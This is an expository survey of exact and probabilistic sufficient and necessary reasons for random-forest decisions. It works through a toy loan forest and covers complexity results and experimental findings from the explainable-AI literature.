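# Almost-sufficient and almost-necessary reasons for the decisions of tree ensembles

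## Random forests and exact reasons for their decisions

A random forest is a machine-learning model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Finance, medicine and e-commerce all use random forests. A single small tree is easy to follow, but a forest's output depends on all its trees together. Nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading through a hundred trees, so researchers in explainable AI compute reasons instead. A sufficient reason is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision, whatever else is true of the case. A necessary reason is a set of facts without which the decision never occurs. Both definitions are often too strict for real forests, so later work relaxes them to hold with high probability rather than always.

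### Classifiers, trees and votes

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed list of classes. The description consists of features, such as a patient's age or the presence of a symptom, and each feature has a domain of possible values. An input (called an "instance" in many papers) gives a value to every feature.

A decision tree is a classifier in which each inner node tests one feature, the result determines which branch to follow, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the class. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, treat a tree as a set of if-then rules, one for each path from the root to a leaf. Exactly one rule applies to each input.

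Each tree in a random forest is trained on a different random part of the training data, so that the trees do not all make the same mistakes. Each tree votes for a class, and the forest outputs the class with the most votes. Other schemes are possible, such as the weighted votes mentioned in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023), but plain majority voting is the original rule and the one assumed from here on.

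A toy forest for loan decisions is small enough to check by hand. It has four yes/no features:

- a: the applicant has a steady income
- b: the applicant has a guarantor
- c: the applicant owns property
- d: the applicant has a long credit history

Tree 1 approves if a holds. Tree 2 approves if b or c holds. Tree 3 approves if a and d both hold. Four yes/no features give 16 possible inputs, and these fall into six groups according to how the trees vote:

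| Inputs | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Output | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, at least one of b and c, d | approve | approve | approve | approve | 3 |
| a, at least one of b and c, not d | approve | approve | refuse | approve | 3 |
| a, neither b nor c, d | approve | refuse | approve | approve | 1 |
| a, none of b, c, d | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1 |
| not a, at least one of b and c | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse | 6 |
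| not a, neither b nor c | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 2 |

So the forest approves exactly when a holds together with at least one of b, c and d. That makes 7 approvals and 9 refusals. (Three trees and two classes rule out a tie.)

People usually explain a forest by scoring the importance of each feature. Potyka and colleagues object that such scores cannot express joint effects, such as drug interactions, or effects that change direction. For example, gaining weight may be healthy for an underweight person and unhealthy for an overweight one. In the loan forest, the guarantor matters only to applicants with a steady income, and a single score for b cannot show that. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021), in *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT*, point out that an explanation from a heuristic explainer, which has no formal guarantee, may fit one input and equally fit another that gets a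 different prediction.

### Sufficient reasons

A partial assignment fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. A completion is a full input that agrees with the partial assignment on every fixed feature. In the loan forest, the partial assignment {a, b} has four completions, one for each way of assigning values to c and d.

An exact sufficient reason for a class is a partial assignment all of whose completions receive that class. In symbols, s is a sufficient reason for class y in a forest F when

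for every input x: if x agrees with s, then F(x) = y.

The set {a, b} passes this test for approval. Tree 1 approves because of a and Tree 2 approves because of b, which is a majority whatever Tree 3 does. The set {a} fails because an applicant with a steady income and nothing else is refused. The set {b, c, d} also fails, because Trees 1 and 3 both refuse an applicant without a steady income.

A sufficient reason stays sufficient when values are added to it, because the longer assignment has fewer completions and all of them were already in the right class. So {a, b, c} is also sufficient, but c can be removed. A sufficient reason is minimal if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. Because adding values preserves sufficiency, it is enough to try removing the values one at a time. The minimal sufficient reasons are {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} for approval, and {not a} and {not b, not c,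 not d} for refusal.

A minimal reason, as the term is used here, need not be the shortest one. The refusal reasons differ in length, and so can the reasons for a single case. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) gives a university admissions example in which one applicant has three minimal reasons for being admitted. One consists of work experience and good grades, and the other two contain three features each. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) instead reserves the word "minimal" for reasons of the smallest size.

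In the loan forest each minimal reason happens to fix the votes of two particular trees, but this is not true in general. Suppose one tree approves when some feature x is "yes", another approves when x is "no", and a third always approves. Every input then gets at least two approvals, so even the empty assignment is a sufficient reason, although it fixes the vote of only one tree. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) introduces the majoritary reason, an assignment that forces a strict majority of the trees to vote for the decision and no longer does so if any value is removed. Majoritary reasons are sufficient, and an algorithm can find one in linear time, but they may contain values that are not needed to guarantee the forest's decision.

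The idea existed in Boolean logic before it was used in explanation. A minimal set of values that forces a formula to be true is called a prime implicant of the formula. Shih and colleagues applied this idea to classifiers and called the result a "PI-explanation". Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, used abductive reasoning to find the same kind of explanation for any model that a constraint solver can represent, which is why it is also called an "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, called it a "sufficient reason". Izza and Marques-Silva then applied the idea to random forests by translating the forest into a propositional formula for a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true. Potyka and colleagues call an abductive explanation "weak" if it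 is not required to be minimal.

Most of these papers start from a given input and consider only reasons that are true of it. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) distinguishes prime implicants, which are properties of the whole classifier, from abductive explanations, which are prime implicants that the given input satisfies. An approved applicant with a steady income and a guarantor, but no property and a short credit history, has just one minimal sufficient reason, {a, b}. The forest's other two reasons for approval do not hold for this applicant. Every input has at least one sufficient reason, because the whole input is always sufficient for its own class.

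### What would have to change

An applicant who has just received a refusal may care less about what guaranteed it than about what would reverse it. A contrastive reason answers that. For a given input, it is a set of features whose values can be changed, with everything else left alone, so that the class changes. As with sufficient reasons, the interesting ones are minimal. Four applicants show how the two kinds of reason compare:

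| Applicant | Output | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | approve | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} | {a}, {b, c, d} |
| a, b, not c, not d | approve | {a, b} | {a}, {b} |
| a, not b, not c, not d | refuse | {not b, not c, not d} | {b}, {c}, {d} |
| not a, not b, not c, not d | refuse | {not a}, {not b, not c, not d} | {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} |

The last column lists features to change rather than values to keep. The applicant in the bottom row needs a steady income and one other change.

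Each of the two right-hand columns determines the other. Reversing a decision requires changing at least one feature in every sufficient reason for it, because any reason left intact still guarantees the old class. So a contrastive reason must share at least one feature with each sufficient reason, and the minimal contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal sets that do so, called minimal hitting sets. Likewise, the minimal sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons. Izza and Marques-Silva credit the result for explanations to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and others, which built on Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on fault diagnosis.

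Their example is a three-tree forest that predicts heart disease. One patient has blocked arteries, chest pain, poor circulation and a weight of 70, and two of the three trees vote "yes". Blocked arteries and chest pain form a minimal sufficient reason, so the prediction stays the same whatever the patient's weight or circulation. Changing only the value for blocked arteries changes the prediction to "no", so that feature is a contrastive reason.

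A yes/no feature can change in only one way. When features have more than two values, some change to the features in a contrastive reason will reverse the decision, but not every change will. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, describe a rejected applicant with a medium grade average and a failed essay, for whom these two features form a contrastive reason. Changing them to a high average and a passed essay reverses the rejection, but changing them to a low average and a passed essay does not.

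### Necessary reasons

Contrastive reasons belong to one input. An exact necessary reason belongs to a class: it is a set of feature values shared by every input that receives the class. Formally, n is a necessary reason for class y when

for every input x: if F(x) = y, then x agrees with n.

In the loan forest, a is necessary for approval because all seven approved inputs contain it. No other value is necessary, since the forest approves an applicant who has only a and c, and another who has only a and b. No single value is necessary for refusal. "Not a" comes closest, because it holds for every refused applicant except the one who has a steady income and nothing else.

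Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, list uses for global necessary reasons. If people want to be in a class, a necessary reason states a condition that everyone must meet to get in. If they want to avoid the class, violating the condition always puts them in another one. A necessary reason can also expose bias. If being male were necessary for a loan, for example, the bias would be clear without examining individual cases.

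Size works in the opposite direction from before. A whole input is trivially sufficient for its own class, so one looks for short sufficient reasons. The empty set is trivially necessary for any class, so one looks for large necessary reasons. The search is simple in outline, because a set of values is necessary exactly when each value in it is necessary on its own, as Potyka and colleagues observe. It is enough to test the values one at a time and collect those that pass. (Each test may still be hard for a large forest.)

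The literature uses "necessary" in more than one sense. Darwiche and Ji use "necessary reason" for what is here called a contrastive reason, and Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, keep that usage for forests. Darwiche and Hirth, like Audemard and colleagues, call a value necessary when it appears in every sufficient reason for one particular input. In that sense b is necessary for the applicant who has only a and b, although the forest approves many applicants without a guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth give the example of a classifier that says "yes" when X, Y and Z all hold, and also when Z holds without X or Y. For the input where all three hold, each value is necessary because changing any one of them gives "no", yet changing X and Y together gives "yes" again. Only Z is necessary for the class as a whole, and "necessary" has this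 class-level sense from here on.

### Exact duality

Contraposition, the rule that "if P then Q" is equivalent to "if not Q then not P", links necessary and sufficient reasons. A condition a is necessary for approval if a holds whenever the forest approves. Equivalently, if a does not hold, the forest does not approve. Since there are only two classes, not approving means refusing, so a is necessary for approval exactly when {not a} is a sufficient reason for refusal.

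The contrapositive of the other sufficient reason for refusal, {not b, not c, not d}, is that every approved applicant has b or c or d. This is a necessary condition for approval, but it is an "or" rather than a set of values, so it does not count as a necessary reason under the definition above. Calautti and colleagues note that an earlier paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, also derives necessary conditions in this form, by negating a minimal assignment that excludes a class. Calautti and colleagues join conditions only with "and", which they consider easier to read, but they also allow comparisons between features, such as "features 1 and 2 have the same value".

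With three or more classes, or with ties, losing a value that is necessary for a class rules out that class but doesn't guarantee any particular other class. For example, in a two-tree forest that Potyka and colleagues use for medical diagnosis, the absence of symptom A is necessary for a negative result. If A is present, the first tree votes "positive", and the forest returns either "positive" or a tie.

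The link also explains why refusal has no necessary reason in the loan forest. A value could be necessary for refusal only if its opposite were enough for approval by itself, but every sufficient reason for approval contains at least two values. More generally, in any two-class forest with yes/no features and no ties, a class has a non-trivial exact necessary reason only if some feature value can force the opposite decision by itself.

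## Why exact reasons can be too strict for an ensemble

The argument for relaxing exact sufficient reasons depends on three claims: people can only use short explanations, exact reasons for an ensemble's decisions are often long, and a few rare exceptions do not spoil an explanation. If these hold, it makes sense to give up a little certainty for a much shorter reason. The claim about length can be proved for some simple forests, and the claim about people has some experimental support. The claim about exceptions is the weakest, because it depends on who is asking for the explanation and why.

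### How long an explanation people can use

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller for the view that more than nine features are probably too many for a human reader. Miller wrote about how many items people can hold in immediate memory or tell apart, so his paper is indirect evidence at best.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an experiment that tested explanations of different lengths on people. Participants saw a setting (such as the weather), an alien's meal preferences, and a set of decision rules. The experimenters varied the number of rules and terms, whether the rules introduced new concepts such as "windy weather", and whether terms were repeated. They measured how long participants took and whether their answers were consistent with the input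 and the explanation.

Longer explanations slow people down. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), extra lines added more time than extra terms within a line, and participants were less satisfied with more complex explanations. Accuracy hardly changed, though it trended slightly downward as explanations got longer. People seem to have taken the time they needed and then mostly answered correctly. But in the experiment the review describes, accuracy fell as well.

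The results in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) are more mixed. The number of new concepts had a statistically significant effect on response time in both domains, but the number of lines did so only in the recipe domain. So length may not be the main difficulty, and five unfamiliar conditions could be harder to use than ten familiar ones.

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined one. The study varied the type of explanation rather than its length.

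Overall, these experiments support a modest version of the claim, that longer explanations take more time and patience. They do not establish a cutoff at nine features or any other number, and they used rule sets and clinical explanations rather than sufficient reasons. Still, a reason with several hundred conditions is surely too long for almost anyone.

### A vote of 25 trees

We can calculate how long exact reasons have to be in a very simple forest. It has 25 trees, and each tree tests a single yes/no feature that no other tree uses. A tree votes "yes" if its feature is "yes", so the forest takes a majority vote over the 25 features. Suppose the forest outputs "yes" for some input.

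An exact sufficient reason has to guarantee a majority even if every feature outside it is "no". That takes 13 features. (There is no exact necessary reason for "yes" apart from the empty one, because the other 24 trees can always reach 13 votes without any given tree.)

Now fix only seven features at "yes" and flip a fair coin for each of the other 18, so that all completions are equally likely. The forest outputs "yes" if at least six of the 18 come up "yes". Of the 262,144 completions, 12,616 have five or fewer, so the probability of "yes" is

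1 − 12,616 / 262,144 ≈ 0.952.

With six features fixed, at least seven of the other 19 have to come up "yes", and the probability is 0.916. So seven features are enough for a threshold of 0.95, compared with 13 for certainty. The gap widens as the forest grows:

| Trees | Features for an exact reason | Features for probability 0.99 | Features for probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
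| 101 | 51 | 21 | 16 |
| 1,001 | 501 | 71 | 51 |

For an odd number n of trees, an exact reason needs (n + 1)/2 features, which grows like n/2. To see how the relaxed size grows, suppose that k features are fixed at "yes". The expected number of "yes" votes is k + (n − k)/2, which is k/2 more than half the votes. The standard deviation is √(n − k)/2. By the normal approximation,

probability of "yes" ≈ Φ(k / √(n − k)),

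where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Reaching 0.95 requires k/√(n − k) to be at least about 1.645. For large n, k is small compared with n, so k is roughly 1.645 × √n. Intuitively, the free votes mostly cancel out and leave an imbalance of around √n votes, which a bloc of similar size can usually overcome. An exact reason has to survive the case where all the free votes go the other way.

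This example favours relaxation. The trees in a real forest share features, so a few values may settle many votes at once and exact reasons may be shorter. The example also assumes that each free feature is "yes" with probability 0.5. If that probability were 0.4, the free votes would lean towards "no", and a reason would have to fix about a sixth of all features to reach even a probability of one half. The number of fixed features would then grow linearly with the size of the forest instead of with its square root.

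Subercaseaux and colleagues give a more extreme example, using a linear model with 1,000 yes/no features rather than a forest. The model adds up the weights of the features that are "yes" and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000 and each of the others has weight 1. Take the input where every feature is "yes". An exact reason must include the first feature, because the others add up to only 999, and it needs 250 of the others to reach the threshold, for a total of 251 features. But fixing the first feature alone gives the same decision with probability at least 0.999999.

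That bound is very cautious. With the first feature fixed, the model outputs 1 unless fewer than 250 of the other 999 features are "yes". The expected number is 499.5 and the standard deviation is about 15.8, so a count below 250 would be almost 16 standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. The other 250 features are irrelevant for nearly any practical purpose, but the exact definition requires them.

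Both examples are artificial, but long reasons also occur in practice. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* reports minimal sufficient reasons with roughly 250 to 330 conditions for the decisions of 85-tree forests that distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s. Shorter exact reasons may exist for the same decisions, but finding the shortest one is usually infeasible.

### The cost of exact reasons

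There are three separate tasks: checking whether a given set of values is sufficient, finding a minimal sufficient reason, and finding the one with the fewest values.

Izza and Marques-Silva showed that analysing a forest can be as hard as analysing a logical formula. Their construction starts with a formula that joins n terms with "or", where each term joins conditions with "and". The forest has one tree for each term, which votes for class 1 exactly when the term is true, and n − 1 trees that always vote for class 1. If no term is true, class 1 gets n − 1 of the 2n − 1 votes and loses. If at least one term is true, it gets at least n votes and wins. So the forest computes the formula, and its minimal sufficient reasons for class 1 are the formula's prime implicants.

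Deciding whether a set of values is a minimal sufficient reason for a forest's decision is D^P-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that combines an NP question with a coNP question. Every "yes" answer to an NP question has a proof that a computer can check quickly, as does every "no" answer to a coNP question. Here the coNP question is whether the set is sufficient, since one counterexample would refute it. The NP question is whether every value in the set is needed, since one counterexample per value would prove it.

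Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compared single decision trees with ensembles of trees:

| Task | Single tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of values is sufficient | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decide whether an input has a contrastive reason of at most a given size | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decide whether an input has a sufficient reason of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
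| Count the completions that keep the class | polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" roughly means feasible for large inputs. Σ₂ᵖ is a class believed to be harder than NP. It covers problems where even checking a proposed answer means solving a coNP problem. Here, one can guess a small set of values but must then solve a coNP problem to check that it is sufficient. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* had already stated this result, but Bassan and colleagues found and closed a gap in the proof. #P is a class of counting problems believed to be harder still. The counting row also suggests that relaxed reasons may be hard to compute, because their definition depends on the proportion of completions that keep the class.

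The number of trees, rather than their size, makes these tasks so much harder for an ensemble than for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues proved that all these tasks stay hard even when every tree has a constant size. An input reaches one leaf in each tree, so k trees with m leaves each have at most mᵏ combinations of leaves, and an algorithm can go through them all when k is small. Three trees with ten leaves each have at most 1,000 combinations, but a hundred such trees could have up to 10¹⁰⁰. For a fixed number of trees, every task in the table takes polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard even for one tree.

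They advise using fewer but deeper trees when explanations matter. This could reduce accuracy. Izza and Marques-Silva tried forests of 30 to 200 trees and chose 100 because those forests were the most accurate.

All these results concern the worst case, and ordinary forests are often much easier. To find one minimal reason, Izza and Marques-Silva write a formula that is true when the forest outputs a different class from the original one. They add the input's values as conditions and use a SAT solver to check whether everything can hold at once. If it can't, the values are sufficient. They then try removing each value in turn, and leave it out if the remaining values are still sufficient. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the number of checks grows only linearly with the number of features. Finding the smallest reason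 instead means solving an optimisation problem over hitting sets.

In practice, finding a minimal reason is much faster than finding a smallest one. Izza and Marques-Silva tested 100-tree forests on 32 datasets with up to 64 features. On a laptop, finding a minimal reason took less than a second on average for all but three of the datasets. The slow cases had many classes, and one input from a ten-class dataset took 14.64 seconds. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* looked for the smallest exact reasons on 15 datasets, with 250 inputs each and a limit of 600 seconds per input. It found them for only ten inputs, all from the same dataset.

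Two papers from 2026 present other exact methods. Ji and Darwiche do the heavy computation once per forest, by compiling it into a logical circuit for each class. They use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts its inputs in order. If the inputs are the trees' votes for a class, the tenth output is true exactly when at least ten trees voted for that class. Replacing each comparator with an "or" gate and an "and" gate turns the network into a circuit for the whole forest. Compilation took at most 7.11 seconds for forests of up to 100 trees, and 323.9 seconds for the slowest 1,000-tree forest.

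To list all the minimal reasons for a decision, however, Ji and Darwiche need a more restricted kind of circuit, which takes far longer to build. For a 100-tree forest on a thyroid dataset with 21 features, building it took about 2,228 seconds per class. Listing every minimal sufficient reason for a decision then took 0.03 seconds on average. With more features, the listing can also be slow. For a forest of only 16 trees on a dataset with 34 features, each decision had 761 minimal sufficient reasons on average, and listing them took 77 seconds.

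Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026), in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*, use a type of programming in which the user writes logical rules and a solver finds the solutions that satisfy them. They compared their method with PyXAI, an existing SAT-based tool, on 20 datasets. The forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6, and the time limit was 100 seconds per input. These are the percentages of cases that each method completed:

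| Task | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
| One minimal sufficient reason | 100.0 | 57.7 |
| One contrastive reason | 60.8 | 100.0 |
| All contrastive reasons | 42.6 | 6.4 |
| One majoritary reason | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| All majoritary reasons | 0.4 | 6.4 |

So for forests of this size, getting one minimal sufficient reason is no longer much of a problem. Getting a short one still is.

### Majoritary reasons

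Majoritary reasons, which force more than half of the trees individually, take less computation to find and still allow no exceptions. A set of values forces a single tree if every leaf that remains reachable gives the right class, which is easy to check. A greedy algorithm can therefore find a majoritary reason without a SAT solver. It starts with the whole input, goes through its values in some order, and removes each value if the remaining ones still force a majority of the trees.

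The drawback is that majoritary reasons can contain redundant values. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* gives the example of a three-tree forest that recognises Cattleya orchids. For a plant with all four of the features in the model, having fragrant flowers and being sympodial (a growth pattern) are enough to guarantee the classification. These two values guarantee a "yes" vote from only one particular tree, but at least one of the other two always votes "yes" as well. The greedy algorithm cannot use this fact, and every majoritary reason for the plant has three values.

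In theory, every majoritary reason for an input can be arbitrarily longer than its minimal sufficient reasons. In the paper's experiments, however, the majoritary reasons found were slightly shorter in most cases. The difference in search methods helps explain this. The researchers ran the greedy algorithm in 50 random orders and kept the shortest majoritary reason, while the SAT-based method returned the first minimal sufficient reason it reached.

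Finding the smallest majoritary reason is NP-complete, which is easier in general than finding the smallest exact reason, but the search did not finish within 600 seconds on datasets with 5,000 and 100,000 features. Stopping the solver after ten seconds still produced reasons that were often much shorter than the minimal sufficient reasons from the SAT-based method.

A decision can also have a huge number of majoritary reasons, so any single reason that a user sees is a somewhat arbitrary choice from a very long list. Where Takemura and colleagues could list them all, they found an average of about 22,000 per decision on a criminal-justice dataset, with 13.9 conditions each. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, there were about 128,000, with 212.9 conditions each. (A condition here is a test from one of the trees, so several can concern the same feature.)

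Majoritary reasons cannot solve the length problem in general, because each one is also a sufficient reason and so can never be shorter than the shortest exact reason. In the vote of 25 trees, a majoritary reason for "yes" has 13 features, the same as a minimal sufficient reason. A reason with only seven features has to allow some exceptions.

### Whether rare exceptions matter

Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who wants to know why her loan application failed. A reason with probability 0.95 lists a few features of her profile such that the bank would reject 95% of applicants who share them. They expect that she wouldn't care much if the true figure were 94.9997%, and would care more about the length of the explanation. That seems right, but it shows only that small changes in the threshold are harmless, not that she can ignore the other 5%.

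Izza and Marques-Silva's objection to heuristic explainers, which concerns them most where safety is critical, also applies to relaxed reasons. The rare exceptions may be the cases that matter most. For example, a reason for sending patients home might hold for 95% of the patients it describes but fail for those with a rare, dangerous condition. The probability depends only on how many such patients there are, regardless of how much a wrong decision would harm them.

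Exceptions can also be very close to the case being explained. If exactly 13 features are "yes" in the earlier vote of 25 trees, any seven of them give the decision with probability 0.952. Changing any one of the other six to "no" still reverses the decision, even though the high probability suggests that they hardly matter. The probability is an average over all completions, and most of them differ quite a lot from this input.

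Such close decisions are common in real forests. Ji and Darwiche calculated the smallest number of features that must change to reverse a decision, and the average was below two for each of their 19 datasets. If changing a single feature is enough, every exact reason for the decision includes that feature, but a relaxed reason may leave it out.

The natural reply is that the bank has not promised its customer a guarantee if it tells her that the reason holds in 95% of cases. But the figure has to be right, and Subercaseaux and colleagues note that overstating it would be misleading and could cause legal problems. They suggest that a model's owner aim slightly above the advertised threshold, to leave room for error in the calculation.

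Reporting the exceptions themselves is harder. In the vote of 25 trees, one sentence is enough: the reason fails if at least 13 of the other 18 features are "no". But a real forest may not have a one-sentence summary, and listing the exceptions as separate combinations of features would take 8,568 minimal exceptions even in this example. Describing every exception could easily add back all the length saved by relaxing the reason.

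Reporting one exception, preferably the one closest to the input, takes less computation. A SAT solver already produces a counterexample when it finds that a set of values is not sufficient, although not necessarily the closest one. A small contrastive reason among the omitted features would be more informative. In the close vote above, the user would learn from it that the decision also depends on a feature that the seven-feature reason leaves out.

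People may not make good use of such warnings. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants spent no more time on cases where the explanation was wrong than on cases where it was right. The study did not test explanations with stated exceptions, but it gives some reason to doubt that readers will slow down for unusual cases on their own. A single exception also makes a relaxed reason useless for proving that a system never makes a certain mistake. An exact reason used in such a proof can be hundreds of conditions long, because a computer can check it and nobody has to read it.

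## Almost-sufficient reasons and the inputs they count

In the vote of 25 trees, seven features kept the class "yes" for 95.2% of their completions. The relaxed definition makes a percentage like this the test that a reason has to pass. Take a forest F, a class y, a partial assignment s, and a probability distribution D over inputs. Then s is a δ-sufficient reason for y, or an almost-sufficient one, when

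P(F(x) = y | x agrees with s) ≥ δ,

where x is a random input that follows D. The probability on the left is the precision of s. If D makes all inputs equally likely, the precision is a ratio of two counts:

precision of s = (completions of s that receive y) / (all completions of s).

In the loan forest, {a} has eight completions, and the forest approves seven of them, so a steady income alone is 7/8-sufficient for approval. The one exception is an applicant with a steady income and none of the other features. An exact reason for approval needs two values, so accepting this exception halves the length of the reason. With a threshold of 0.9, {a} no longer qualifies, and the shortest reasons are again the exact ones.

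Setting δ to 1 recovers the exact definition only if every input has positive probability under D. If some inputs have zero probability, a 1-sufficient reason can still fail on them.

### Where the definition comes from

The definition goes back to *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019), a preprint that was later revised and published as *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021). It concerns a function of yes/no variables and one particular input. A set of features is δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ when those features are fixed at the input's values and all the others are chosen at random.

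Wäldchen and colleagues had neural networks in mind, especially image classifiers. Changing a small patch of an image can change the class the network assigns to it, so an exact reason has to cover a large part of the image, even when the object in it is small. They also point out that many practical explanation methods already test features by randomising the rest, so the relaxed definition describes what those methods were meant to compute. They argue that any good explanation should contain a δ-relevant set, though they don't consider such a set a complete explanation.

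In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to features and classes with more than two values. Their example is a tree with three features, which have four, four and two possible values. For the input they chose, an exact reason has to fix two features. Fixing only the two-valued feature leaves 16 completions, of which 15 keep the class. The precision is therefore 0.9375, so that feature alone is enough if the threshold is 0.93. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), Izza, Huang and colleagues call the same thing a "probabilistic abductive explanation".

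### Reasons for an input and reasons for a class

A δ-relevant set is defined for one input, which determines both the feature values and the class. Potyka and colleagues start from a class instead of an input, so any partial assignment can be a δ-sufficient reason for that class.

This makes little difference for exact reasons, because an input that agrees with an exact sufficient reason for a class always receives that class. An input that agrees with a relaxed reason may receive a different class. The refused applicant with a steady income and nothing else agrees with {a}, which is 7/8-sufficient for approval, and also with {not b, not c, not d}, which is exactly sufficient for refusal. So one person can agree with two high-precision reasons for opposite decisions. Before using a class-level reason to explain a decision to someone, one has to check that the forest put them in that class.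 The instance-level definition includes this check, because a reason has to preserve the decision that the applicant received. For the refused applicant, {a} preserves the refusal with a precision of only 1/8.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define a "global" reason that differs from both. It is a set of features with no values attached. Each input fills in its own values, and the average of the resulting precisions has to reach δ. For the single feature "steady income" in the loan forest, the calculation is as follows:

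- The eight inputs without a steady income each have precision 1, since the forest refuses them all.
- The seven approved inputs each have precision 7/8.
- The one refused input with a steady income has precision 1/8.

The average is 57/64, or about 0.89, so the income feature determines most decisions. The average does not show which income value leads to which class.

Potyka and colleagues leave out ties, so they divide by the number of completions that receive some class. By this count, the presence of symptom A in their two-tree diagnosis forest is 1-sufficient for "positive", although it is not an exact sufficient reason because some patients with A get a tie. Counting ties as failures would give a lower precision. Only about 2% of the sampled cases in the three forests they tested were ties, so leaving them out probably made little difference to most of their results.

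### Average scores instead of decisions

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, also explain individual inputs, but they measure sufficiency differently. Their classifier gives each input a score between 0 and 1, and the decision is positive if the score reaches a decision threshold T. For a set of features fixed at the input's values, they compare two quantities:

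- The same-decision probability is the probability that a random completion gets the same decision. This is the precision under another name, which they credit to a 2012 paper by Chen, Choi and Darwiche.
- The expected prediction is the average score of a random completion.

They decide on the expected prediction. For an input with a positive decision, they look for the partial assignment z that agrees with the input and

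maximises the expected prediction of z, subject to |z| ≤ k.

Wang and colleagues put no threshold on either quantity. The only limit in their definition is k, the maximum number of features. T is part of the classifier and is unrelated to δ. They mention that one could instead fix a minimum expected prediction and look for the smallest set that reaches it, but note that a good minimum is not always easy to choose. An earlier definition by Khosravi and others did use a threshold. As Wäldchen and colleagues describe it, the expected score only has to stay on the same side of the decision threshold. For a classifier that outputs only yes or no, this is essentially δ-relevance with δ = 1/2.

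In the loan forest, expected prediction and precision differ when the score is the share of trees that approve and T = 1/2. Given {a}, Tree 1 approves every completion, Tree 2 approves 3/4 of them, and Tree 3 approves half. The expected prediction is the average of these shares, 3/4, while the precision is 7/8. If an applicant has all four features and the explanation may include two, the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} tie with precision 1. Their expected predictions are 5/6, 5/6 and 11/12. The pair {a, d} has the highest because the trees approve unanimously for more of its completions.

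Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage. The same-decision probability treats a score just above the threshold like a score of 0.99, but a doctor, for example, wants to know how likely a patient is to have cancer, not only whether the score is above the threshold. They also had a computational reason, since the same-decision probability is NP-hard to compute even when both the classifier and the model of the data are very simple. The expected prediction of a forest is much easier to compute for some models of the data. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, one can handle each tree separately, as in the loan calculation, which is not possible with a majority vote.

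A high expected prediction also puts a floor under the precision. Let p be the precision, and let U be the highest score that any completion can get. Completions that keep the positive decision score at most U, and the others score below T, so the expected prediction EP is at most pU + (1 − p)T. Rearranging gives

p ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T).

For {a}, the bound is (3/4 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = 1/2, well below the true value of 7/8. But the bound can also be nearly exact, and then the precision can be low even when the expected prediction is well above one half. Suppose that 40% of the completions get all the votes in a 101-tree forest, and the other 60% get 49 votes and narrowly lose. The expected prediction is about 0.69, but the precision is only 0.4, and the bound is 0.38.

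To find a good set, Wang and colleagues keep the best few candidates of each size and extend them one feature at a time. If several sets have the same expected prediction, they take the one most probable under their model of the data. They tested the method on boosted forests, which add up the trees' scores instead of counting one equal vote per tree. On a census dataset with 11 features, exact explanations needed 39% of the features on average, while 18% were usually enough for an average precision of 0.95. For images of handwritten 3s and 5s, ten pixels gave an average precision of 0.99. Finding explanations with up to 30 pixels took 347 seconds on average, using 16 threads.

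### When the class is common anyway

Suppose a forest approves 90% of inputs. The empty assignment, which fixes no features, then has precision 0.9, so it is a 0.9-sufficient reason for approval. It correctly shows the applicant that the forest approves almost everyone, but it contains no information about the applicant. Because it is the shortest possible reason, a search for the shortest 0.9-sufficient reason for approval always returns it.

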